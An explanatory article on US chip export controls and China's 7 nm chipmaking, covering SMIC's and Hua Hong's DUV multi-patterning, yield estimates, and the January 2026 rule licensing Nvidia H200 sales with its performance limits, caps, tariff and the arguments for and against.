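# Hua Hong's 7-nanometre chip plans and the US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China

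## Before 2025: US export controls and how China reached 7 nm without the most advanced machines

In March 2026, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reported that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was preparing to make 7-nanometre (7 nm) chips in Shanghai with the technology company Huawei. Three months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump had announced that the US company Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government. Both developments followed a series of US export controls, and another Chinese company, SMIC, had already learned to make 7 nm chips despite them.

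### Foundries and process generations

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors in late 2018. Both companies designed the chips themselves and paid the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which leads the world market, to manufacture them. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, ranks third with about $9.3 billion of revenue in 2025, and Hua Hong ranks sixth with about $4.5 billion, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

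Foundries improve their manufacturing in generations, called process nodes, and label each with a number of nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation with more tightly packed transistors, but it is a name rather than a measurement. On TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, the pitch (the distance from one gate or wire to the same point on the next) is 57 nm for transistor gates and 40 nm for the finest wires, according to WikiChip, an online reference on chip technology.

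According to WikiChip, TSMC's N7 process fits about 3.3 times as many transistors into the same area as its older 16 nm process. It also runs about 30 per cent faster at the same power, or draws about 55 per cent less power at the same speed. An AI chip is largely an array of arithmetic units working in parallel, so adding transistors increases calculations per second fairly directly. As a rough estimate, moving a 16 nm design to N7 and filling the same area with more of the same circuits would give 3.3 times the work for about 1.5 times the power (3.3 × 0.45). Real designs scale less neatly. A country confined to an older process can still build AI computers, but it needs more chips and much more electricity to get the same result.

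### Two kinds of US control

The United States restricts the sale of finished AI chips to China, which limits how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. Separately, it restricts the sale of chipmaking machines, which limits how much they can produce themselves. In 2026, Washington loosened one of these policies while tightening the other.

Before 2022, the US government mostly targeted individual companies through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that it has reasonable cause to believe act, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company some or all of the goods covered by US export rules, and each entry includes the policy officials will use to judge applications. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add names by majority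 vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. According to CSIS, the department concluded a year later that the listing had not achieved its goals. Huawei was designing its own replacements for US chips and paying foreign foundries to make them on American machines. So in May and August 2020 the department widened its foreign direct product rule, which places foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction if their makers relied on certain US technology. From August the rule covered any chip made for Huawei in a plant that used that technology. Huawei's worldwide revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, and its phone business suffered most.

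The US added SMIC itself to the Entity List in December 2020, but the rule was badly worded. Officials would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Hardly any machine is used only for those chips. CSIS's industry sources said the overlap with equipment for 14 nm and older chips was more than 90 per cent in some cases. Suppliers truthfully said so in their licence applications, which officials often approved. Reuters, in an analysis cited by CSIS, counted 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. CSIS's sources said officials started refusing nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021.

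In 2022 the US widened its policy from named companies to the whole of China. The Commerce Department wrote that year to Nvidia and its rival AMD to restrict exports of their top AI chips, according to an April 2026 Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. It also wrote to the leading US toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to restrict shipments to advanced Chinese plants. These "is-informed" letters impose a licence requirement on the recipient at once, without a published rule. The April 2026 letters about Hua Hong were of the same type. The restrictions then became general rules, which the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), began to apply on 7 October 2022.

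The October rule required a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, or a computer containing one, and BIS would presume denial. The rule's tool provisions covered more than listed machines. Exporters needed a licence for any item under US rules, however ordinary, if they knew it was bound for a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, or for one whose capabilities they could not determine. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants, even to service a foreign machine. BIS reviewed applications case by case for plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. CSIS thought the administration wanted to push Chinese chip manufacturing back to a level before 14 nm, rather than just freeze it.

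The main steps that followed appear below, drawn mostly from the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| Date | Finished AI chips | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, by letter | Limits on Nvidia's and AMD's top AI chips | Limits on Lam, Applied Materials and KLA shipments to advanced plants |
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced chips and computers; catches Nvidia's A100 and H100 | New list of controlled tools; licence requirement for supplies to advanced plants and for help from US persons |
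| October 2023 | New performance measures; catches Nvidia's A800 and H800 | More detailed tool specifications; exceptions for some foreign-owned plants in China |
| December 2024 | China-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor | Controls on DUV and multi-patterning techniques and on tools that serve both old and new nodes; wider reach over foreign-made tools; 140 more organisations on the Entity List |

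Nvidia met each new US threshold for chip exports with a product just below it. After October 2022 it made the A800 and H800 for China by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, without cutting the chips' own processing. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS responded with new limits based on what each chip could compute. One measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Another, performance density, divides that figure by the chip's area. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fewer processing cores than the H100 but plenty of fast memory, and Washington changed course on that chip in 2025.

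Tools are harder to control, because the United States does not make all of them. The most advanced lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, come only from ASML in the Netherlands. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government in early 2020 to deny ASML a licence to export EUV machines to China. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was poised to ship them at the time. Fortune (2024) reported in March that ASML still had no licence.

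That left the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their tool controls in 2023 after negotiations with Washington, but CSIS judged that these steps came too late to have their full effect. ASML may not sell China its most accurate DUV machines either. According to heise online, the limit is an alignment accuracy of 1.5 nm, although less than 1 nm is already possible. The limit does not cover less accurate machines or any machines already in Chinese plants.

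*U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts four more far-reaching US updates in the Biden administration's last months, including one on 2 December 2024. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to US census figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service. These figures exclude equipment that US companies shipped from third countries, and CSIS says they build much of their equipment in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

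### How to print a 7 nm layer with DUV light

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask and projects a shrunken image onto a wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips take shape together. The light changes a sensitive coating, and etching then carves the exposed pattern into the material underneath. Plants repeat this layer by layer. The smallest feature that one exposure can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as:

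CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

These DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. According to ASML, their aperture could not exceed 1 without water, but immersion lithography, which passes the light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, allows 1.35. At the physical limit, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML quotes 38 nm for a production machine, the NXT:2000i scanner, under the most favourable illumination. That is the width of one line, and the gap beside it must be equally wide, so the finest pitch from a single exposure is about 76 nm. But the wires on TSMC's N7 have a pitch of 40 nm. EUV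 light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a limit of about 10 nm.

Multi-patterning closes the gap for DUV. In its plainest form the plant prints and etches half of the lines, then coats the wafer again and prints the other half in the spaces between. The more powerful method lets chemistry do the dividing:

1. The machine prints a row of temporary ridges at a pitch it can manage, say 80 nm.
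2. The plant covers the ridges with a thin film and etches straight down, so that the film survives only on the ridges' side walls.
3. It removes the ridges. Each leaves two thin walls behind, and the walls now stand 40 nm apart.
4. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer below.

Engineers call this self-aligned double patterning. If the plant treats the walls as new ridges and repeats the steps, the pitch halves again, to 20 nm, which is called quadruple patterning. According to an article on the industry site SemiWiki, quadruple patterning with immersion machines can reach the same 20 nm, and even 5 nm or 3 nm chips are possible in theory without EUV, at "spiraling costs". TSMC stopped at a wire pitch of 40 nm on N7 so that double patterning would be enough.

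This process produces parallel lines. Real circuits need lines that stop and start, so the plant has to use further exposures to cut them in exactly the right places. Around 2016, Semiconductor Engineering reported ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip made with immersion alone, against 9 with EUV alone. ASML had a new EUV machine to sell, and chipmakers planned to mix the two techniques, so the difference in a real plant would be smaller.

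Extra steps raise costs by using more machine time and delaying each finished wafer. They also lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If, for illustration, every lithography step left 99 per cent of the chips intact, 91 per cent would survive 9 steps and 71 per cent would survive 34. Much of the loss comes from errors in overlay, the accuracy with which each pattern sits on the one before. A 7 nm process tolerates an error of about 3.5 nm on the finished product and a 5 nm process about 2.4 nm, according to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. ASML's older NXT:1980D meets the 7 nm requirement. Quadruple patterning adds another problem because it creates three separate critical dimensions, and an executive of Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that "they all must be identical".

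### SMIC gets there

These methods were already publicly known when SMIC adopted them. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, pointed out that Intel had done the same and that only politicians and the press thought EUV was indispensable at this node. Earlier reports, mentioned by heise online, describe SMIC's technology as a copy of TSMC's N7.

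SMIC used its first attempt, a process it called N+1, to make chips for mining cryptocurrency. CSIS dates the first sales to July 2022 at the latest and possibly to July 2021. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. TechInsights examined one of the mining chips for *SMIC's Next Generation Process* and found features small enough to count as 7 nm, but could not tell from the silicon which machines had made them. eeNews Europe noted that the features were spaced further apart than on TSMC's improved 7 nm process or Intel's 10 nm process.

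On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, designed the phone's Kirin 9000S processor, and SMIC made it using N+2, its second 7 nm process. Chinese state media called the phone proof that the sanctions had failed.

That overstates it, though the phone was awkward for Washington because the October 2022 rule was supposed to push SMIC back, and SMIC had advanced. But CSIS reports that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, well before the rule, and had been able to buy the equipment legally. In 2021 SMIC mainly needed practice in running the machines it had. Foreign advisers helped, and after October 2022 only the Americans among them had to stop. The phone is therefore better evidence about the weak controls of 2020 than about the stricter ones of 2022, which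 had been in force for less than a year. CSIS does criticise one part of the 2022 rule, the restrictions based on a tool's end use, which it thought had loopholes to close and were not working as intended.

The phone's chip still depended on foreign equipment. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on ASML's immersion machines, as Reuters noted in 2026, and Fortune reported that the Mate 60 Pro's chip was made partly with US tools. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant needs. CSIS also thought Huawei had very likely designed the chip with American software, probably a pirated copy.

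In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the same small processor core, Arm's A510, in two phone chips: a Huawei chip made by SMIC on its N+2 process and a Qualcomm chip made by Samsung on a 4 nm-class process. Performance and power use were about equal. The comparison is unusually clean because the core design is identical and only the manufacturing differs. SemiAnalysis attributed part of the result to Samsung's troubles, so it does not show that SMIC had caught up with the leading chipmakers.

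### The Kirin 9030

SMIC used its next process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as a further development of SMIC's 7 nm technology, denser than N+2 but well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown published in June 2026, gives the fullest public measurements. SemiAnalysis cut open the Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a late 7 nm process that uses EUV, and imaged both with electron microscopes.

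By their figures, N+3 packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5 per cent more than N6's 107.7 million. Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks in rows of fixed height, and N+3 is denser because its cells are shorter. Both processes space their gates 57 nm apart, so the cells are equally wide per gate, but SMIC's are 228 nm high and TSMC's 240 nm. SMIC saved the height partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor instead of off to one side.

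The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, down from about 40 nm on N+2, and the cross-sections suggest quadruple patterning. The next two layers up have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. These are at the limit of double patterning, which can halve the 76 nm pitch that an immersion machine can print in one exposure. The comparable layers on N6 have pitches of about 40 nm and do not appear to need more than double patterning. SMIC's lowest wires also have a finer pitch than the 36 nm on Intel's newest processors, which prompted the question in the article's title, but Ahmad and Wagner call the comparison cherry-picked. It covers only one layer, and Intel's process is far denser overall.

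Greater density has not made Huawei's chips power-efficient. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer arithmetic on 1 watt, or more than five times as much per watt. Even a core from Apple's 2020 M1 chip is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's at about the same power. The Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes also reported a significant efficiency gap in July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

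Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to SMIC's N+3 process, which lags behind those that Apple and Qualcomm now use, and partly to Huawei's core designs, which do about as much per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. The comparison does not show how much each factor contributes. It suggests that a Chinese AI chip made on N+3 would start at a disadvantage in electricity use against a rival made on TSMC's newer processes, but phone tests cannot show how large that disadvantage would be.

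Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process, if SMIC applied quadruple patterning to more layers and shrank the cells again. They expect that step to be harder than the last one, cost more and leave less margin for error. Huawei's own plan relies increasingly on stacking layers of logic, which raises the number of transistors in a package without finer printing.

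### What anyone knows about SMIC's yields

A teardown is done on a working chip, so it doesn't show how many chips SMIC threw away. The public yield figures are estimates or come from unnamed sources, and they differ.

After the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023, CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* said 7 nm yields from DUV machines could be as low as 15 per cent. That same year, SemiAnalysis wrote of SMIC's "good yield". In late January 2024, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Bloomberg News that a company in SMIC's position could not reach high volumes without EUV: "The yield is going to kill you." Wennink knew the machines well, but he also ran the only company that sells EUV machines. US Commerce officials had said they saw no evidence of 7 nm production at scale.

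The most specific figure, from March 2025, is for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. It comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, as quoted in a SemiWiki forum post. CSIS calculated that a wafer holds roughly 80 of these chips, and a source told it that about 20 per cent, or 16, were fully functional. Some of the others worked at reduced performance, but customers showed little interest in them.

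These claims conflict less than they seem to, because yield depends on chip size: a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The Ascend 910B covers about 666 square millimetres and the Kirin 9030 about 140. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random across the wafer, a defect rate that leaves 20 per cent of the larger chips intact leaves about 71 per cent of the smaller ones. The percentages are only illustrative, since the two chips may not share a process version and real defects cluster. Even so, the difference in size means SMIC could have a respectable phone-chip business and a poor yield on AI chips while using the same machines.

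TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) made a similar distinction. It accepted N+3 as production quality for phones but expected yields on the much larger chips that data centres need to be too low for the process to be viable. That conclusion depends on what buyers will pay. At a yield of 20 per cent, each good chip costs five times what it would if every chip worked, which would make a phone processor too expensive to sell. heise online remarked that cost would matter less for Chinese AI accelerators, and customers who cannot count on buying Nvidia's chips have few alternatives.

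Money cannot make up for lost machine time, however, because a Chinese foundry cannot just order ASML's best machines. Multi-patterning sends each wafer through the immersion machines repeatedly, and a wafer with 64 bad chips takes as much machine time as a perfect one. CSIS named heavy machine use and low yield as the two problems of making 7 nm chips this way.

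## April 2025 to January 2026: Washington moves from blocking the H20 to licensing the H200

### The H20: blocked, licensed and mostly unsold

At the start of 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence. The chip's fast memory suited it to inference (running finished AI models), which usually depends more on memory speed than training does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the H20 was 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100 and urged BIS to block shipments immediately.

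Nvidia (2025) told investors that on 9 April 2025 the US government informed it that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, officials privately told the leading AI chip companies and foundries that month that the controls now also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes per second (TB/s), regardless of its computing speed. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with its memory each second, and the H20's is 4.0 TB/s. By December BIS had not added this limit to its published regulations. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 chip, and that the H20's fast connections had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers.

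Nvidia first expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion but recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, for chips in stock and supplies it had promised to buy. It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the new requirement, about a tenth of its total revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

In late July the government reversed course and began reviewing licence applications for the H20. Within weeks some Chinese customers had their licences, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In return, officials expected 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that no published regulation required the payment, and Nvidia warned in a stock exchange filing that a demand for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies hoping to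 sell sensitive technology to China.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the geopolitical issues went away, according to Capital Brief. The issues persisted, and in its February 2026 annual report Nvidia put its total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, or 3 per cent of the lower figure.

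Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying the H20, though accounts differ on how formally. Tom's Hardware described a restriction on purchases by technology companies, while IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) described a ban on imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. CFR thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". It argued that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that rejecting the H20 made sense only as a way to get something better, unless officials had misjudged the shortage. Washington did offer a better chip next, but Beijing would also have refused the H20 if it simply wanted to reserve the market for Huawei, so the episode alone does not establish its motive.

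### The December announcement

The H20, H100 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia also wanted to sell China chips from the next generation, Blackwell. The likely candidate was the B30A, a version for the Chinese market. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the B30A would reportedly offer half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, so a customer could match the B300's performance by buying twice as many. In November the Trump administration decided not to allow exports of any such chip.

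On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a compromise on social media: Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. AMD and Intel would get a similar opportunity. According to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology allies of the president had reportedly pressed the White House to loosen the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) remarked that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China in return.

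Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024. By late 2025 it was a generation old, but few AI companies had switched entirely to newer chips. According to IFP, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation, Hopper.

### Which chips fit under the limits

On 13 January 2026, BIS released the rule implementing the announcement, and the rule took effect two days later. Until then, BIS had presumed it would deny applications for chips of this class. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS judges an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS and the other reviewing agencies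 can still refuse any application.

The official TPP formula also appears in the annex to a presidential proclamation of 14 January, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets count the same way, so multiplying their figures by the bit length gives the chip's score. If the score differs between bit lengths, the highest one applies.

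Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the theoretical speed by skipping zeros arranged in a regular pattern. The official definition excludes the shortcut, so the speed has to be halved to 1,979. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives 15,832, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. Using the unhalved speed would give 31,664 and wrongly suggest that the rule bars the H200, which it names.

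The H20 figure of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second comes from a reseller's listing that Tom's Hardware found. Multiplying 296 by 8 gives 2,368. The Japanese bank MUFG (2025) published matching rounded values of 2,400 and 15,800.

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Training usually depends on processing power and inference on bandwidth, so a Chinese company that already owns H20s would benefit most from the H200 in training.

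Nvidia's Blackwell chips are above the limit. Published comparisons allow rough estimates of their TPP. IFP puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, which implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C. CFR puts the best US chip at about five times the best Chinese one, which implies about 60,000 for the B300. The B30A has half the B300's performance, or about 30,000. A separate IFP estimate of how H200 production would displace the B200, another Blackwell chip, implies a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200.

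| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both |
| B30A | about 30,000 | about 4,000 | Above the TPP limit |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 8,000 | Above both |

The B30A comes closest to qualifying. The rule's text joins the two limits with "and", so the B30A can't qualify on bandwidth alone, as it could under the "or" in CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. According to IFP, the B300 does three times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, which raises its TPP by half. Using 8-bit figures only, the B30A's TPP would be about 20,000, just inside the limit, but the rule requires the highest result, which excludes the chip.

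A chip made only for China would face a further obstacle, because BIS bases the volume a company may export on the volume it has sold in the United States.

### The conditions on a licence

For each chip model, the total computing power an exporter sends to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS counts shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so the limit is cumulative rather than annual. Because American buyers had largely switched to Blackwell by 2025, the H200's allowance was unlikely to grow much.

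*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS 2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, estimates the size of the cap. They used data from the research group Epoch AI to put Nvidia's total H200 sales at about two million and assumed that 85 per cent had gone to US customers. China could buy half that number, or 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names in the rule, brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CFR assumed that US customers had bought all two million, so it estimated that China could buy one million H200s and potentially another million H100s. It noted that Chinese companies had reportedly already ordered two million H200s. Both estimates depend on outside guesses about Nvidia's sales, and BIS could also change the cap.

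Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for their advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. This condition could stop most exports if read strictly. TSMC makes the H200 on the same 4 nm-class process as Blackwell, and its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory was even scarcer. CNAS reported that SK Hynix, which had roughly 60 per cent of the world market, had sold out through 2026. IFP estimated that if memory makers could not increase output, every 100,000 H200s built for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Chips already in a warehouse would meet the condition more easily than new production, since the memory and foundry time they required have already been used.

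Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample rather than every chip.

Most of the remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is party to the deal. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures. Many likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, so the exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company may not give model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not listed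 in the application unless BIS agrees.

American exporters can collect these promises, but they and BIS have little means of checking them inside China. CFR pointed out that Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. CNAS noted that Chinese law obliges commercial firms to assist the military and security services. It also recalled an earlier failure, in which Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend processors. CNAS suggested that BIS could at least require chips to report their location, which Nvidia had reportedly begun to make possible. That would help to find chips that had moved, but it would not reveal who was using them remotely.

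### Why chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS applies the case-by-case policy only to exports from the United States. It still presumes denial for shipments to China from any other country and for sales to Chinese-owned data centres abroad. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where the laboratory tests them, before it can send them to China.

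The import triggers the payment Trump had announced. His proclamation of 14 January put a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips, using a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation rules out the refunds that importers can often claim on goods they later re-export. It exempts chips for large US data centres, repairs, research, startups and most other American uses, so the tariff applies mainly to chips imported for re-export.

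The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, and CNAS suggested that the testing requirement might be a way around this. Covington (2026), a US law firm, also expected foreign-made chips to incur the tariff when they arrived for testing. The tariff gives the payment a published legal basis, which the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue never had. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) that the tariff is not specific to China. A company that imported H200s into the United States and then sold them to a customer in Europe would also pay it.

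The tariff applies to two narrow performance bands. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200. The other is around the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 and fits the MI325X. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) inferred that the administration would license only those two chips, although weaker chips such as the H100 also qualify under the rule. CNAS calculated that licensing every eligible chip would raise the cap from about 890,000 H200-equivalents to 2.3 million.

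There may be a gap in the first band. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a lower-powered card, the H200 NVL, which has a TPP of about 13,400 based on Nvidia's published figures. At that level, the card would qualify for a licence but fall below the tariff's lower threshold. Customs officials might still apply the tariff, because the annex requires them to use the highest performance the manufacturer claims for the chip.

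### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, gave the administration's reasoning in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Kress had made the argument more fully for Nvidia in August. She said the company wanted "to win the support of every developer" and that American AI technology could become the world's standard if US companies competed globally.

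The argument depends on how much work it takes to switch chips. Developers who have written and tuned software for Nvidia's chips must redo much of that work to use Huawei's, so most have little reason to switch while Nvidia's are available. If the United States cuts off the supply, they have to learn Huawei's system, and Huawei gains users who find its faults and help fix them. Some evidence supports the first part of the argument, that developers stay with Nvidia while they can. IFP, which opposed the sales, reported that Huawei's software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, and that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

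Supporters also argue that revenue from China helps pay for Nvidia's next designs, and that whatever a Chinese cloud company spends on Nvidia's chips it cannot spend on Huawei's. The sums could be large, since China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls, according to CFR. CFR also reported that the December decision was partly a response to fears that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. If the supporters are right, H200 sales would take orders from Huawei and weaken the business case for new Chinese chip plants, while a continued ban would speed up their construction.

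The Carnegie Endowment took a milder position. It thought a "slow drip" of exports might increase Nvidia's share of the Chinese market while keeping America's overall lead in computing power, though it also saw risks, including to relations with allies. The outcome would then depend more on how many licences BIS approved, and how quickly, than on the rule.

### The case against

Critics objected first to the number of chips. CFR senior fellow Chris McGuire warned in the council's collection of responses to the announcement that three million H200s in a year would at least triple the computing power that China could otherwise add. The January cap of 890,000 ruled out that many, at least on paper. But IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that sales up to the cap would still raise China's total processing power to more than 250 per cent above its projected 2026 level.

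The baseline for such percentages is uncertain. CNAS averaged two very different forecasts to estimate that Chinese plants would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with high-bandwidth memory limiting output. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip. At the conversion rate above, the forecasts equal about 230,000 and 555,000 H200s. The cap would therefore allow sales of about one and a half to four times China's own production.

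IFP estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more money, and that the Chinese government would probably cover part of the difference. It expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unlimited. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on whether American companies can use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

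Others emphasised the military risks. Michael Horowitz, also at CFR, pointed to research showing that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia chips, and argued that military competition could peak sooner than commercial competition. IAPS concluded that sales would help prohibited military users because nobody could feasibly control who used the chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar point about private Chinese companies at a committee hearing on 14 January, according to Mayer Brown. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy. In December, Mast had introduced a bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license advanced chips for China, much as it receives for arms sales.

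Critics predicted that the sales would do little to change Chinese chipmaking. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of CFR wrote that Beijing "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". IFP expected Beijing to sustain demand for Huawei's chips by requiring purchases and restricting foreign chips, whatever Washington allowed. It cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would increase its output of Ascend chips by about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026, and saw no reason why H200 sales would make SMIC cut back.

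### Customers or machines

The disagreement is over whether demand or supply limits Chinese chipmakers. If Huawei is short of customers, it loses an order for every H200 that Alibaba buys, and enough lost orders would slow investment in Chinese plants. If it is short of chips, it can sell everything it gets from the foundries, and imported H200s add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales.

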